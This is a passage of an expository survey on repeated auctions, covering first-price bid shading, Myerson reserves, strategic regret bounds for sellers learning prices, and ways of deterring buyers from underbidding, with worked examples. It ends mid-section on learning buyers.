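# Seller revenue in repeated auctions when buyers learn to shade their bids

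## First-price auctions, bid shading and the revenue a seller can expect

In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins the item and pays her bid. A buyer who bids the item's full value to her gains nothing by winning, so buyers bid less, which is called bid shading. How much a buyer shades her bid depends on what she expects her rivals to bid. If the same seller holds such auctions repeatedly, it also depends on what she has learned from earlier rounds and how she thinks the seller will react to her bids. Sellers of online advertising run these auctions billions of times a day, and they worry that buyers with enough practice will push prices down. Researchers in auction theory and online learning (the study of algorithms that choose repeatedly and adjust to the results) have worked out when this worry is justified and what a seller can do about it. They use benchmarks from the theory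 of a single auction.

### Two auction formats

Each buyer has a private value for the item, which is the most she would pay for it. Only she knows this value. Her payoff is her value minus her payment if she wins, and zero if she loses. The seller knows only a probability distribution F, where F(x) is the chance that a buyer's value is at most x.

In a second-price auction the highest bidder also wins, but she pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's best bid is therefore her true value, whatever the others bid. *Learning in repeated auctions* (Nedelec, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2021) gives the short proof, which goes back to the economist William Vickrey. Suppose the item is worth $10 to her. If she bids more than $10, the outcome changes only when the highest rival bid is between $10 and her bid, and then she wins at a loss. If she bids less, the outcome changes only when the highest rival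 bid is between her bid and $10, and then she misses out on a profit.

The winner of a first-price auction pays her own bid, so the argument for bidding her full value no longer holds. *Bid Shading by Win-Rate Estimation and Surplus Maximization* (2020) gives a simple example in which an item is worth $10 to one buyer and her only rival bids $1. A bid of $1.01 earns her $8.99, while a bid of $10 earns her nothing. Usually she does not know the rival's bid. If a bid of b wins with probability G(b), a buyer with value v expects a payoff of G(b)(v − b). Lowering b increases her profit if she wins but reduces her chance of winning, and the best bid balances the two.

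In either format the seller can add a reserve price, the lowest bid at which she will sell. In a second-price auction, the winner then pays the larger of the reserve and the second-highest bid. Reserves matter most when there is little competition. Nedelec and colleagues give the example of New Zealand, which sold radio spectrum in 1990 through second-price auctions without reserves. The government expected to raise about NZ$250 million but raised about NZ$36 million.

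### An example with two buyers

Suppose two buyers each have a value drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. On average, the higher value is 2/3 and the lower is 1/3. If both buyers bid their full values in a first-price auction, the seller earns 2/3 on average.

Buyers in a first-price auction will not bid their full values, since winning would then bring them no gain. Suppose there are two buyers, with values drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, and one bids half her value. If the other has value v, a bid of b (up to 1/2) wins with probability 2b and brings an expected payoff of 2b(v − b), which is largest at b = v/2. Each buyer therefore does best to bid half her value when the other does, which makes this pair of strategies a Nash equilibrium. The higher of the two values averages 2/3, so the seller's expected revenue is 1/3. A second-price auction also brings 1/3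 on average, since both buyers bid truthfully and the winner pays the lower value. With n buyers, the equilibrium bid is (n − 1)/n of the value, so when there are ten buyers, each shades her bid by only a tenth.

A reserve of 1/2 raises the seller's expected revenue from 1/3 to 5/12, and no other reserve brings more. The item goes unsold one time in four, when both values are below the reserve, but buyers with values above it bid more. In the first-price equilibrium, a buyer with value v bids v/2 + 1/(8v), so a buyer with value 1 bids 5/8 instead of 1/2. Expected welfare, the value of the item to whoever gets it, falls from 2/3 to 7/12, and each buyer's expected payoff falls from 1/6 to 1/12.

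With one buyer, the seller's revenue depends entirely on the reserve price, because without one the buyer can win by bidding almost nothing. If her value is uniform on [0, 1], the item sells at a reserve of p with probability 1 − p, so expected revenue is p(1 − p). This peaks at 1/4 when p is 1/2. The item is worth 1/2 to her on average, so the best reserve captures half of the available welfare.

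| Expected revenue or welfare | One buyer | Two buyers |
|---|---|---|
| First-price auction if buyers bid their full values | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| First-price equilibrium without a reserve | 0 | 1/3 |
| Best reserve (1/2) | 1/4 | 5/12 |
| Expected welfare if the highest-value buyer always gets the item | 1/2 | 2/3 |

### Three meanings of eroded revenue

Shading erodes revenue in the sense that the seller earns less than if buyers had bid their full values. In the two-buyer example, it cuts expected revenue from 2/3 to 1/3. Switching to a second-price auction would not recover the difference, because buyers there bid their full values but the winner pays only 1/3 on average. The seller would earn 2/3 only if buyers bid as they do in a second-price auction but paid as they do in a first-price auction.

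It can also mean that revenue has fallen below the one-shot equilibrium. If two practised bidders settle on bids that bring the seller 1/5 a round, her loss is real, because a second-price auction with truthful bidders would have brought her 1/3.

Revenue can also be compared with the Myerson revenue, the most that any single auction can earn from rational buyers, which is 5/12 here. A seller who sets no reserve earns 1/12 less than this even when her buyers bid exactly as equilibrium theory predicts. If she sets the best reserve, the one-shot equilibrium revenue equals the Myerson revenue in this example, so any shortfall comes from how the buyers behave.

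### What the revenue theorems assume

The two formats earn the same 1/3 because of the revenue-equivalence theorem. Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, proved that a seller's expected revenue depends only on who gets the item for each combination of values and on the payoff each buyer would expect if her value were the lowest possible. If two buyers' values differ slightly, the one with the higher value could bid as the other does, win equally often and enjoy the item a little more. Her equilibrium payoff must therefore rise with her value at a rate equal to her chance of winning. So the rule for who wins and the payoff at the lowest value together determine the buyers' expected payoffs, and the seller gets the remaining welfare.

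The same reasoning led Myerson to the auction with the highest expected revenue. A buyer's virtual value is v − (1 − F(v))/f(v), where f is the density of F. This is her value less a deduction for the payoff that the seller must leave to buyers with higher values. Expected revenue equals the expected virtual value of the winner, provided that a buyer with the lowest possible value expects a payoff of zero. The seller should therefore sell to the buyer with the highest virtual value, and keep the item if every virtual value is negative. For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the virtual value is 2v − 1, which is negative below 1/2, so the seller should set a reserve of 1/2 however many buyers there are. When all buyers share one distribution and virtual values rise with values, a first-price or second-price auction with this reserve is optimal.

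The result covers any selling procedure that has an equilibrium, because each can be matched by one in which buyers report their values and have no reason to lie. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (Zhao, 2026) therefore defines the Myerson revenue as the highest revenue from any auction in which honest bidding is optimal and never leaves a buyer worse off in expectation, and uses it as the benchmark for each round of a repeated auction.

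The assumptions are that buyers and seller are risk-neutral (they care only about expected money), that they know the distributions from which the values are drawn, that the values are independent, that buyers play a Nash equilibrium, and that nobody takes part if they expect to lose by it. For first-price and second-price auctions to earn the same expected revenue, the buyers' values must also come from the same distribution, since otherwise the buyer with the highest value might not win a first-price auction.

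Independence between buyers' values matters more than it may seem. Myerson gives an example in which two buyers each value the item at 10 or 100. Each knows her own value and thinks the other's is twice as likely to match it as to differ. A buyer who reports 10 must also take a side bet, in which she pays the seller 30 if the other buyer reports 100 and receives 15 if the other reports 10. An honest low-value buyer breaks even on the bet on average. A high-value buyer who pretends to be low loses 15 on average, which cancels her gain from pretending. The seller's expected revenue is 70, which is all of the expected welfare.

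### Why display advertising raised the question

An ad exchange auctions the ad space on a web page each time the page loads. In January 2017, no major display exchange was known to run first-price auctions, according to *Bid Shading in The Brave New World of First-Price Auctions* (2020). AppNexus, Index Exchange and OpenX began switching to them later that year, according to *Optimal No-regret Learning in Repeated First-price Auctions* (2020). During 2019, the first-price share of auctions rose from 40% to nearly 100%. Google was the last of the big exchanges to switch. All of its Ad Exchange traffic was on first-price rules by December 16, 2019, according to a Google release note (2019). Some exchanges kept a second-price option.

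Distrust was one motive for the switch from second-price to first-price auctions. The winner of a second-price auction cannot see the bid that is supposed to set her price, and *Bayesian Nash Equilibrium in First-Price Auction with Discrete Value Distributions* (2019) reports that some advertisers no longer trusted exchanges to follow the rules.

Competition between exchanges is another explanation, which Paes Leme, Sivan and Teng (2020) worked out in *Why Do Competitive Markets Converge to First-Price Auctions?* for buyers who use the same bidding rule on every exchange. With the two buyers above and two equally large second-price exchanges, each exchange earns 1/3 per auction. If one switches to first-price, buyers respond to the mixture by bidding two thirds of their values, so that exchange earns 4/9 and the other earns 2/9. If the other then switches too, buyers bid half their values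 and both exchanges earn 1/3 again, so each exchange gains from its own switch but their total revenue doesn't change. When exchanges set different reserves, total revenue does depend on the formats. Even so, Paes Leme and colleagues prove that if exchanges choose between first-price and second-price auctions and set their own reserves, every exchange picks first-price in any equilibrium where none of them randomises.

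After the change to first-price auctions, bidding one's full value was no longer a good strategy, and buyers' software had to learn how far below it to bid. In *Rolling out first price auctions to Google Ad Manager partners*, Bigler (2019) promised buyers better data for this learning: after each auction, Google would show them the minimum bid that would have won. Publishers would receive data on all the bids submitted to their auctions.

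### What changes when the auction repeats

Repeating the auction undermines all but two of these assumptions. It doesn't affect risk-neutrality, and it need not make one buyer's value depend on another's. But buyers who are still learning may not know the distributions and may not be in equilibrium. A bid can also affect later rounds, because the seller may use past bids to set future reserve prices. Nedelec and colleagues point out that this gives a buyer reason to bid below her value even in a second-price auction, so the seller can rely less on the expected revenue of 1/3 from truthful bidding than in a one-shot auction. A buyer may also accept a loss in some rounds if she expects to come out ahead overall.

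How much the seller can gain from this last possibility depends on whether buyers' values change over time. In some models, often those of bargaining and durable goods, a buyer draws a value once and keeps it for every round. In others she draws a new, independent value each round, as when every advertising slot comes with a different reader. Laffont and Tirole (1988) summarise the classic results for a seller who can commit to a long-term contract. The seller can do no better than repeat the best one-shot offer when values are fixed, but can reach full efficiency from the second period on when they are redrawn each round.

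Suppose the single buyer now faces 100 rounds. If her value is drawn afresh each round, the 100 items are worth 50 to her on average, and she knows no more than the seller about which ones she will want. Agrawal, Daskalakis and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Repeated Auctions under Heterogeneous Buyer Behavior*, describe the crude way to exploit this, which is to charge her just under 50 in advance and then give her every item free. She accepts because refusing would leave her with nothing, and the seller earns almost 1/2 a round, twice the Myerson revenue. If her value is the same in every round, the offer fails half the time. A buyer who values each item at 0.9 accepts it but one who values each at 0.2 refuses, and the seller averages 1/4 a round as before. Bergemann and Välimäki (2017), in *Dynamic Mechanism Design*, state the general principle that a buyer profits from what she privately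 knows when she signs the contract, but not from what she and the seller are equally uncertain about.

When buyers look ahead and draw new values for each auction, the seller's expected revenue is at most the expected welfare. With several buyers, this is the expected highest value among them, as Agrawal, Balkanski and colleagues (2019) note in *Dynamic First Price Auctions Robust to Heterogeneous Buyers*.

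To sell in advance, the seller must also announce a rule for all rounds and credibly commit to it. The buyer has to understand the rule, expect the relationship to last and trust the seller not to change the terms after being paid. Agrawal, Daskalakis and colleagues doubt that advertisers generally meet these conditions, given the number of exchanges and their uneven reputations. A first-price format helps a little with trust, since a winner can check that she paid her own bid, but it does not commit the seller to a reserve price for the next round.

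Buyers' foresight can therefore help or hurt the seller. A buyer who considers only the current round would reject the advance payment because it brings her no benefit in that round, while a buyer who looks ahead accepts it if she trusts the seller. But if the seller has promised nothing and sets each reserve from earlier bids, a buyer who looks ahead has an additional reason to bid low, beyond ordinary shading.

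## Bidding low today to get a lower price tomorrow

A seller offers one item in each of ten rounds to a single buyer who values each item at 0.8. The seller does not know this value, so she posts a price of 0.5 in the first round to learn about it. If the buyer accepts, she charges 0.75 in the other nine rounds. If the buyer refuses, she charges 0.25 in those rounds.

A myopic buyer, who considers only the current round, accepts because the price of 0.5 is below her value of 0.8. She gains 0.3 in the first round and 0.05 in each of the other nine, or 0.75 in all. A buyer who knows the seller's rule and looks ahead refuses. She gains nothing in the first round but 0.55 in each of the next nine, or 4.95 in all.

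| Total over ten rounds | Buyer buys at once | Buyer refuses at first | Seller posts 0.5 throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's payoff | 0.75 | 4.95 | 3 |
| Seller's revenue | 7.25 | 2.25 | 5 |

The seller's plan earns 7.25 from a myopic buyer but only 2.25 from one who looks ahead. If the seller had posted a price of 0.5 in every round regardless of the buyer's actions, the buyer would have had no reason to refuse and the seller would have earned 5.

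Impatience weakens the buyer's reason to refuse. Suppose she multiplies the value of a gain by a discount factor γ for each round she must wait, and let S = γ + γ² + … + γ⁹. Buying at once is then worth 0.3 + 0.05S to her and refusing is worth 0.55S, so she buys at once only if S is below 0.6, which requires γ below about 0.375. Even a buyer who values a gain in the next round at only 40% of the same gain now will refuse.

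When only one bidder turns up, an auction with a reserve is equivalent to a posted price, since she either meets the reserve or goes without. Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013), in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, note that this happens in a sizeable share of auctions on ad exchanges.

### The no-learning theorem

The seller in the example could try smaller price changes, more test rounds or random prices, but under fairly common assumptions, no such rule earns more on average than a fixed price. Albert, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?*, call this the no-learning theorem and give a proof that goes back to Vanunts and Drutsa (2019).

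The seller sells one item a round to the same buyer for T rounds. The buyer's value for the item is drawn once from a distribution the seller knows and stays the same in every round. The seller announces and commits to a rule that sets each price from the buyer's earlier responses. The buyer and seller both care equally about every round. Under these assumptions, no rule has higher expected revenue than posting the Myerson price, the best price for a single sale, in every round.

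To prove it, take any pricing rule. For each possible value, work out which purchases would bring a buyer with that value the highest total payoff. Then use the rule to construct a single sale:

1. The buyer reports a value.
2. The seller works out what a buyer with that value would do over the T rounds.
3. The seller picks one of the T rounds at random, each with probability 1/T.
4. If a buyer with the reported value would have bought in that round, the actual buyer gets the item at that round's price. Otherwise there is no sale.

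The buyer's expected payoff from a report is 1/T of what she would get in the repeated game by acting like a buyer with the reported value. The plan that suits her true value is already her best, so she has no reason to lie. She also cannot expect a loss, because she could refuse every offer in the repeated game. Myerson's result therefore applies to the single sale, and its expected revenue is at most the Myerson revenue. Since the original rule has the same expected revenue per round on average, no rule can average more than the Myerson revenue per round, and a fixed Myerson price achieves exactly that average.

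In the ten-round example, suppose the buyer's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A buyer with a value above 0.25 does best to refuse in the first round and then buy at 0.25 in the other nine. The matching single sale gives her the item at 0.25 with probability 9/10. Her value is above 0.25 with probability 0.75, so this sale earns 0.9 × 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.17, on average. A fixed price of 1/2 earns an average of 0.25 a round.

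The proof works only if the buyer's value stays fixed, because otherwise a single reported number does not determine what the buyer would do. When values change from round to round, the seller can earn more than the Myerson revenue, for example by selling all the items in advance.

The seller can reach the Myerson revenue if she commits to her future prices. Without this commitment, if the buyer accepts a price of 0.5, she learns that his value is at least 0.5 and is tempted to charge more next time. The buyer expects this and becomes reluctant to accept. Economists call this the ratchet effect, and Laffont and Tirole studied it in contracts between a firm and its regulator.

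The third premise is that the buyer and seller are equally patient. If they discount the future at the same rate, the proof still works, with the seller picking earlier rounds more often in step 3. If the buyer is less patient, no single set of probabilities gives both the buyer's payoff and the seller's revenue, so the proof fails.

The seller must also be free to post any price. Albert and colleagues give an example in which the buyer's value is 8, 35 or 96 with equal probability. The Myerson price is 96, which brings in 32 a round. If the seller can post only 22, 40 or 61, or pick among them at random, her best fixed policy brings in 23⅓ a round. Over two rounds, she earns more by posting 61 and, if the buyer refuses, switching to a random price that averages 35. This brings in 26⅙ a round, still less than 32.

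Learning helps more in other settings. Albert and colleagues study a wider class of games in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower with private information responds. When the follower's payoffs are random, the probability that the leader can profit from learning approaches one as the number of possible follower types grows. Pricing is an exception partly because, at the best fixed price, some type of buyer is always indifferent between buying and refusing, so the seller cannot cleanly separate those who accept from those who refuse.

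### Strategic regret and the buyer's horizon

Amin and colleagues asked what a seller can learn when the buyer is less patient than she is. They first needed a suitable measure of success. A pricing algorithm usually counts as no-regret if its average revenue approaches that of the best fixed price in hindsight, given how the buyer responded. But if a buyer with a value of 0.8 accepts only prices below 0.05, the best fixed price in hindsight is just under 0.05, and a no-regret seller finds that price.

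They proposed strategic regret instead. This is the difference between what the seller would earn if she knew the buyer's value and what she does earn when the buyer knows her algorithm and responds in his own best interest. If the value v is fixed, strategic regret over T rounds is Tv minus revenue. In the ten-round example it is 8 − 2.25 = 5.75. If the value changes from round to round, the benchmark is the revenue from the best fixed price for a seller who knows the distribution of values.

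The buyer's discounted horizon, T_γ, measures her patience. It is the sum of the weights she puts on the T rounds. With a discount factor of γ, the sum is 1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(T−1), which approaches 1/(1 − γ) as T grows. A buyer with a discount factor of 0.99 has a horizon of less than 100 rounds, however long the game lasts.

Amin and colleagues proved that for any pricing algorithm, there is some buyer value between 0 and 1 for which strategic regret is at least T_γ/12. If the buyer does not discount the future, T_γ equals T, so the average loss per round does not approach zero as T grows.

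The proof again reduces the game to a single sale, but the seller now picks one round at random, with probability proportional to the buyer's weight on it. The buyer again has no reason to lie. If her value is uniform on [0, 1], the item is worth 1/2 to her on average, but no such sale can earn more than 1/4 on average. The average shortfall is at least 1/4, so the shortfall must be at least that large for some value. Amin and colleagues use a looser constant, which gives the 12. The proof then shows that the seller's actual shortfall, which counts every round in full, is at least as large as the discounted one. This is clear if the buyer never pays more than her value. If she sometimes pays more, she does so to get better prices later, and counting later rounds in full makes those gains larger.

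Amin and colleagues support the assumption that buyers are impatient by pointing out that an ad quickly loses value if it is aimed at someone who has just looked at a product, or if it is for a film that has already opened. This is plausible for a short campaign. But suppose an advertiser enters a thousand auctions a day and discounts the future by 1% a day. Over ten years, her horizon is about 100,000 auctions and the lower bound is about 8,000 times the highest possible value of an item, which is a small loss when spread over 3.65 million auctions. Over a month of 30,000 auctions, her horizon is about 26,000 auctions and the lower bound is about 2,200 times the highest possible value, a much larger loss per auction.

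### Making refusals expensive

A seller who cannot change the buyer's patience can still make lying less profitable. Amin and colleagues suggest starting at a price of 1 and lowering it by a small, constant percentage after each refusal. Once the buyer accepts, the price stays fixed. With 10,000 rounds, each refusal lowers the price by about 1%. The buyer must give up a whole round's gain to get this reduction, so an impatient buyer soon stops waiting. Strategic regret is at most on the order of T_γ√T, so the average loss vanishes if T_γ grows more slowly than √T.

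When the buyer's value changes between rounds, the seller uses a different method. She divides the game into phases of 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on. In each phase she tries every price on a list several times, then charges the most successful one for the rest of the phase. Once the tests are over, the buyer has no reason to lie, because her responses no longer affect any price. During the tests, the buyer can mislead the seller only by turning down many good offers. Longer tests therefore deter lying and give the seller better estimates. The method needs a finite list of prices and a distribution of values without sudden jumps.

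Falling prices can lose the seller revenue even when the buyer is honest. If the price drops in small steps, she goes many rounds without a sale before it reaches the buyer's value, and if it drops in large steps, it may end up far below that value. *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Mohri and Muñoz Medina, 2014) proves that for any sequence of falling prices, there is some buyer value for which the seller loses at least about √T/4 over T rounds.

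Searches that move up and down are faster but easier to manipulate. In a binary search, which starts at 1/2 and halves the range of possible values each time, one false refusal can keep the price below half of the buyer's value for good. Mohri and Muñoz Medina therefore have the seller repeat any refused price for r rounds before lowering it. To get a lower price, the buyer must turn down the same offer r times, and by then she has heavily discounted the gains from the lower price. They show that a buyer with value v refuses a price p below her value only if

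v − p < γ^r (d + γu) / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ^r)),

where d is the most that the price can fall after a refusal and u is how much it rises after a purchase. Suppose γ is 0.9 and neither change exceeds 1/2. If the seller repeats refused prices for 50 rounds, the buyer will lie only about prices within 0.05 of her value. With r = 1, the condition rules out nothing.

They combine this penalty with a search that Kleinberg and Leighton (2003) designed for honest buyers. The seller raises the price in equal steps until the buyer refuses, then searches the last step again in much smaller steps. The search needs only about log log T refusals, or about six for a million rounds. With the penalty, strategic regret is at most on the order of T_γ log T log log T. To choose r well, the seller needs an upper limit on the buyer's discount factor. If she sets this limit too low, the buyer may gain by waiting out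 the penalty.

The seller must also know T in advance, which is often unrealistic. *On consistency of optimal pricing algorithms in repeated posted-price auctions* (Drutsa, 2017) explains that if a seller who doesn't know T never again asks for more than a refused price, her average loss does not vanish, even with penalty rounds. An earlier algorithm by Drutsa avoids this by later trying prices above refused ones. The 2017 paper adds an algorithm that never lowers its price. For a given discount factor, both have strategic regret on the order of log log T.

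No posted-price method can do better than this as T grows. Kleinberg and Leighton showed that a loss of order log log T is unavoidable even with an honest buyer.

### Menus with two options

With a posted price, the buyer can only accept or refuse, and if she refuses, the seller earns nothing in that round. In *The Power of Menus in Dynamic Pricing*, Zuo (2026) lets the seller also offer a cheaper option that gives the buyer the item with a probability below one. The cheaper option could instead be a fraction of the item or a lower level of service.

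The seller keeps a range of possible values for the buyer, from a to a + w, and offers her two options. The full option gives her the item for a + w²/2. The cheaper option gives it to her with probability 1 − w, and she pays (1 − w)a whether or not she gets it. The full option is better for her by w(v − m), where v is her value and m is the midpoint of the range. A myopic buyer therefore picks the full option if her value is above the midpoint and the cheaper one if it is below.

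At first the range is from 0 to 1, and the menu amounts to a posted price of 1/2. A buyer with a value of 0.8 accepts, and the new range is from 0.375 to 1. It starts a little below 1/2 so that a buyer whose value is close to 1/2 stays in the range whether or not she accepts. The seller now offers the item for 0.570 or a 37.5% chance of it for 0.141. The buyer would gain 0.230 from buying the item and 0.159 on average from buying the chance, so she buys the item. If her value were 0.5, she would lose 0.070 by buying the item but gain 0.047 on average by buying the chance.

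To deter lies, the seller offers the same menu for a number of rounds that depends on the range and the buyer's discount factor. If the buyer switches between options during this time, the seller never sells to her again. A buyer who wants the seller to underestimate her value must therefore choose the worse option repeatedly before she benefits.

Zuo proves that strategic regret is then at most a constant times T_γ, so for a buyer with a given discount factor, the total loss stays below a fixed limit even if the game goes on forever. With posted prices, each refusal loses the seller a whole sale however narrow the range has become, whereas the menu's cheaper option becomes almost as good for the seller as the full one. When the range is 0.01 wide, the cheaper option gives the buyer a 99% chance of the item for 99% of the lowest possible value. The loss per round therefore shrinks with the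 range. Each menu stays in place longer than the one before, but the time in place grows much more slowly than the loss per round shrinks, so the total loss is limited.

| Seller's method | Upper bound on strategic regret, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Falling prices (Amin and colleagues) | T_γ √T |
| Repeating refused prices (Mohri and Muñoz Medina) | T_γ log T log log T |
| Returning to prices above refused ones (Drutsa) | T_γ log T_γ log log T |
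| Two-option menus (Zuo) | T_γ |

Zuo also lists a posted-price bound of log T + T_γ log T_γ from Haghtalab and colleagues (2022). This bound is better than Drutsa's when the buyer is patient, but worse when T is very large and the discount factor is fixed.

Menus cannot remove the dependence on T_γ. Zuo shows that the lower bound of Amin and colleagues also holds for menus, with a different constant. He also shows that the seller could not do better by asking the buyer for her value at the start. The result applies to a single buyer with a fixed value and a constant discount factor, which the seller knows. The seller must also be able to credibly threaten never to sell again, although carrying out the threat would lose the seller money. A buyer who pays for a 37.5% chance has to trust the seller to run the lottery fairly, which may be hard for advertisers who already distrust the exchanges.

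### Reserves learned from several bidders

Sellers with several bidders can use their past bids to set a reserve price. Kanoria and Nazerzadeh (2020), in *Dynamic Reserve Prices for Repeated Auctions*, say that this is widespread, and reserves based on auction theory raised revenue in a field experiment at Yahoo!. The models in this part and the next use second-price auctions, in which bidders would bid their full values if the reserve did not depend on their bids. Any shading therefore comes from the seller's learning from their bids.

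Kanoria and Nazerzadeh consider two bidders whose values are uniform on [0, 1] and new in every round. The seller sets the same reserve price for both, choosing the reserve that would have earned the most on a long record of past bids. If both bid honestly, the reserve settles at 1/2 and revenue is 0.417 a round. If one of them instead bids 0.378 whenever her value is between 0.378 and 0.667, and bids honestly otherwise, the reserve falls to 0.378. Her payoff rises from 0.083 to 0.109 a round, and revenue falls to 0.383. Without any reserve the seller would earn 0.333, so a single bidder's shading removes about 40% of the revenue the reserve had added.

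A bidder can profit from this by shading her bids only slightly. Suppose she lowers only the bids that are close to the reserve, and this reduces the reserve by a small amount ε. She sometimes loses an item she would have won, but this happens with probability about ε and costs her about ε each time, so her expected loss is of order ε². Her gain from the lower reserve is of order ε. A bidder without rivals can bid next to nothing in every round, and the reserve will fall toward her bids.

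Abeille, Calauzenes and colleagues (2018), in *Explicit shading strategies for repeated truthful auctions*, worked out what happens when all bidders respond in this way. The seller treats past bids as true values and designs the Myerson auction that would maximize revenue if they were. In equilibrium, a bidder with value v bids the average of what bidders with values of v or more would bid in a first-price auction without a reserve.

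With two bidders and uniform values, first-price bids are half the value, so this formula gives a bid of (1 + v)/4. All bids lie between 1/4 and 1/2. A seller who treats these bids as values calculates that the best reserve is 1/4, which every bid meets. The winner pays the lower bid, which averages 1/3, so the seller earns as much as she would without a reserve, and each bidder's payoff is 1/6 instead of 1/12. Bidders with values below 1/3 bid more than the item is worth to them and sometimes win at a loss. They accept these losses because their high bids lead the seller to believe that the lowest possible value is 1/4, so she has no reason to set a higher reserve.

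The seller loses all the revenue the reserve would have added, but this is very little when there are many bidders. For n bidders with uniform values, the best reserve adds 1/((n + 1)2ⁿ) to revenue per auction. This is 1/12 with two bidders, about 0.005 with five and less than 0.0001 with ten. Competition therefore protects the seller even if her learning rule does not, except in auctions with only one or two serious bidders, where she most needs a reserve.

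Abeille and colleagues conclude that sellers should return to first-price auctions without reserves, or at least stop adjusting reserves to individual bidders' past bids. But the seller in their model never notices that bids differ from bidders' true values, so their results may overstate how easily bidders can mislead an experienced seller.

*Reserve Prices in Repeated Auctions* (Hummel, 2018) reaches a similar result in a model where only the bidders know the distribution of values and the seller tries to learn it. In every equilibrium, the bidders bid as if their values came from a lower distribution. The shading can be so severe that the seller would rather give up on learning and commit to the reserve that is best for the lowest distribution she considers possible. That reserve may be much too low for the bidders she faces, but it gives them no reason to shade.

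### Setting each reserve from the other bidders' bids

Kanoria and Nazerzadeh propose a way for the seller to keep learning from bids without rewarding low ones. The seller sets a separate reserve for each bidder, using only the other bidders' past bids. This reserve is the price that would have earned the most if the seller had offered it to each of those other bidders separately. A bidder who bids low may therefore reduce her rivals' reserves, but not her own.

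A bidder might still gain by bidding too high, since this raises her rivals' reserves. Suppose the seller first excludes everyone who bids below her own reserve and then sells to the highest remaining bidder. With two bidders and uniform values, one of them can bid 1 whenever her value is at least 1/2. The seller concludes that 1 is the best reserve for the other bidder, who can then never win. The overbidder now faces no competition and a reserve of 1/2, so her payoff rises from 1/12 to 1/8.

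Kanoria and Nazerzadeh prevent this by selling only to the highest bidder. If she misses her reserve, nobody gets the item, so excluding a rival doesn't help the others. Honest bidding is then an equilibrium. With enough past bids, revenue can get as close as the seller likes to the Myerson revenue. Kanoria and Nazerzadeh expect thousands of auctions to be enough. They also suggest dropping all reserves in a few random rounds without telling the bidders which. Otherwise a bidder whose value is below her reserve has no particular reason to bid honestly, since any bid below the reserve loses.

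The method needs at least two bidders, and it works best if their values are independent draws from the same distribution. If one bidder usually values the items far more than the rest, a reserve based on her rivals' bids will be much too low for her. When the distributions differ only slightly, the loss is proportional to the square of the difference. The items may also differ, as long as the seller can observe the features that matter.

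Honest bidding is best for a bidder only if the others are honest too. If two bidders agree to bid low, each lowers the other's reserve and both benefit. The method does not require bidders to be impatient, though. Bidders in this model care about their average payoff over an endless series of auctions. A posted-price seller could not learn anything useful from such a buyer if the buyer's value were fixed.

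Kanoria and Nazerzadeh describe an entry fee for each round, based on the other bidders' bids, that takes nearly all of the bidders' expected gains. Other mechanisms are designed to capture the same gains by rewarding bidders whose average bids stay high.

### Learning from a few secret rounds

Huh and Kandasamy (2025), in *Strategy-robust Online Learning in Contextual Pricing*, protect the seller by making it unlikely that any particular bid will affect later prices. In their model, which is not a second-price auction, several buyers return repeatedly, but only one appears in each round. Everyone sees a description of the item or the buyer, and the seller uses a simple formula to set the price from it. The buyer submits a sealed bid before seeing the price and buys at that price if her bid is at least as high.

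The seller changes an ordinary learning algorithm in two ways. She draws the price at random in a small share ε of rounds. She also updates her formula using only a few randomly chosen rounds, without telling buyers which ones.

Random prices make underbidding costly immediately. If a buyer bids d below her value, a random price falls between her bid and her value with a probability of about d, and she then misses an average gain of d/2. Since she does not know which prices are random, underbidding costs her about εd²/2 on average. The secret updates limit what she can gain from it, because her bid will probably not affect later prices. If updates are rare enough, all bids are within ε/4 of the true values in every Nash equilibrium. This result is stronger than Kanoria and Nazerzadeh's, which shows that honest bidding is one equilibrium but perhaps not the only one.

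Under this guarantee, the seller's average loss per round, compared with the best fixed formula, shrinks only to the order of ε, not to zero. Huh and Kandasamy prove that no efficient algorithm of this kind can bring the loss to zero, even when buyers bid honestly, unless a widely held conjecture about the limits of computation is false.

The method also requires impatient buyers, and the seller learns more slowly when buyers are more patient. With ε = 0.1 and a discount factor of at most 0.9, the seller learns from about one round in 18 million under the formula in Huh and Kandasamy. This number comes from a worst-case proof, so a seller could perhaps learn from more rounds in practice. But as the discount factor approaches one, the share of rounds the formula allows for learning falls to zero.

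## Kinds of learning buyer and what makes one sophisticated

Most of the buyers discussed so far knew the seller's rule and worked out their best response to it. But an advertiser who doesn't know how an exchange sets its reserve prices, or doesn't believe what the exchange has announced, has to learn from her own results. How much a seller can earn depends on how buyers learn and how far ahead they look.

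The following example distinguishes most kinds of buyer. A single buyer values the item at 1 in every round of a repeated first-price auction, and she sees the reserve before she bids. The reserve starts at 0. In each later round, it is 0 if she bid at least 0.4 in the previous round, whether or not she won, and 0.9 otherwise.

### Buyers who plan

When the reserve is 0, a myopic buyer bids 0 and gets the item free. The next reserve is 0.9, so she bids 0.9 and gains 0.1, which brings the reserve back to 0. She alternates between the two bids, and her gain averages 0.55 a round.

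A k-lookahead buyer maximises her expected payoff over the current round and the next k rounds. Agrawal, Daskalakis and colleagues define this one round at a time. The k-lookahead payoff from a bid b is

U_k(b) = E[payoff from b now + max over b′ of U_{k−1}(b′) in the next round],

where U_0 is the payoff in the current round alone, which is what a myopic buyer maximises. The expectation covers her future values and any randomness in the seller's rule.

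In the example, looking one round ahead is enough to change the buyer's behaviour. If she bids 0 when the reserve is 0, she gains 1 now and 0.1 in the next round. If she bids 0.4, she gains 0.6 now and can take the next item free, for a total of 1.6. She therefore bids 0.4. In the next round she repeats the calculation and bids 0.4 again, so she takes the free item only in the last round. She averages 0.6 a round.

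Limited lookahead differs from the discounting of the previous section because a k-lookahead buyer gives full weight to the next k rounds and none to later ones. If she has rivals, her payoff also depends on what they do. Agrawal, Balkanski and colleagues assume only that she avoids dominated strategies, not that she predicts her rivals' behavior correctly. A strategy is dominated if some other strategy does at least as well whatever her rivals do, and better in at least one case.

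### Learning which bid pays

A learning buyer disregards the seller's announcements and goes by past payoffs. Let u_t(b) be what a bid of b would have earned in round t, given that round's reserve and rival bids. If her actual bids are b_1, …, b_T, her regret is

Regret = max over b of Σ u_t(b) − Σ u_t(b_t).

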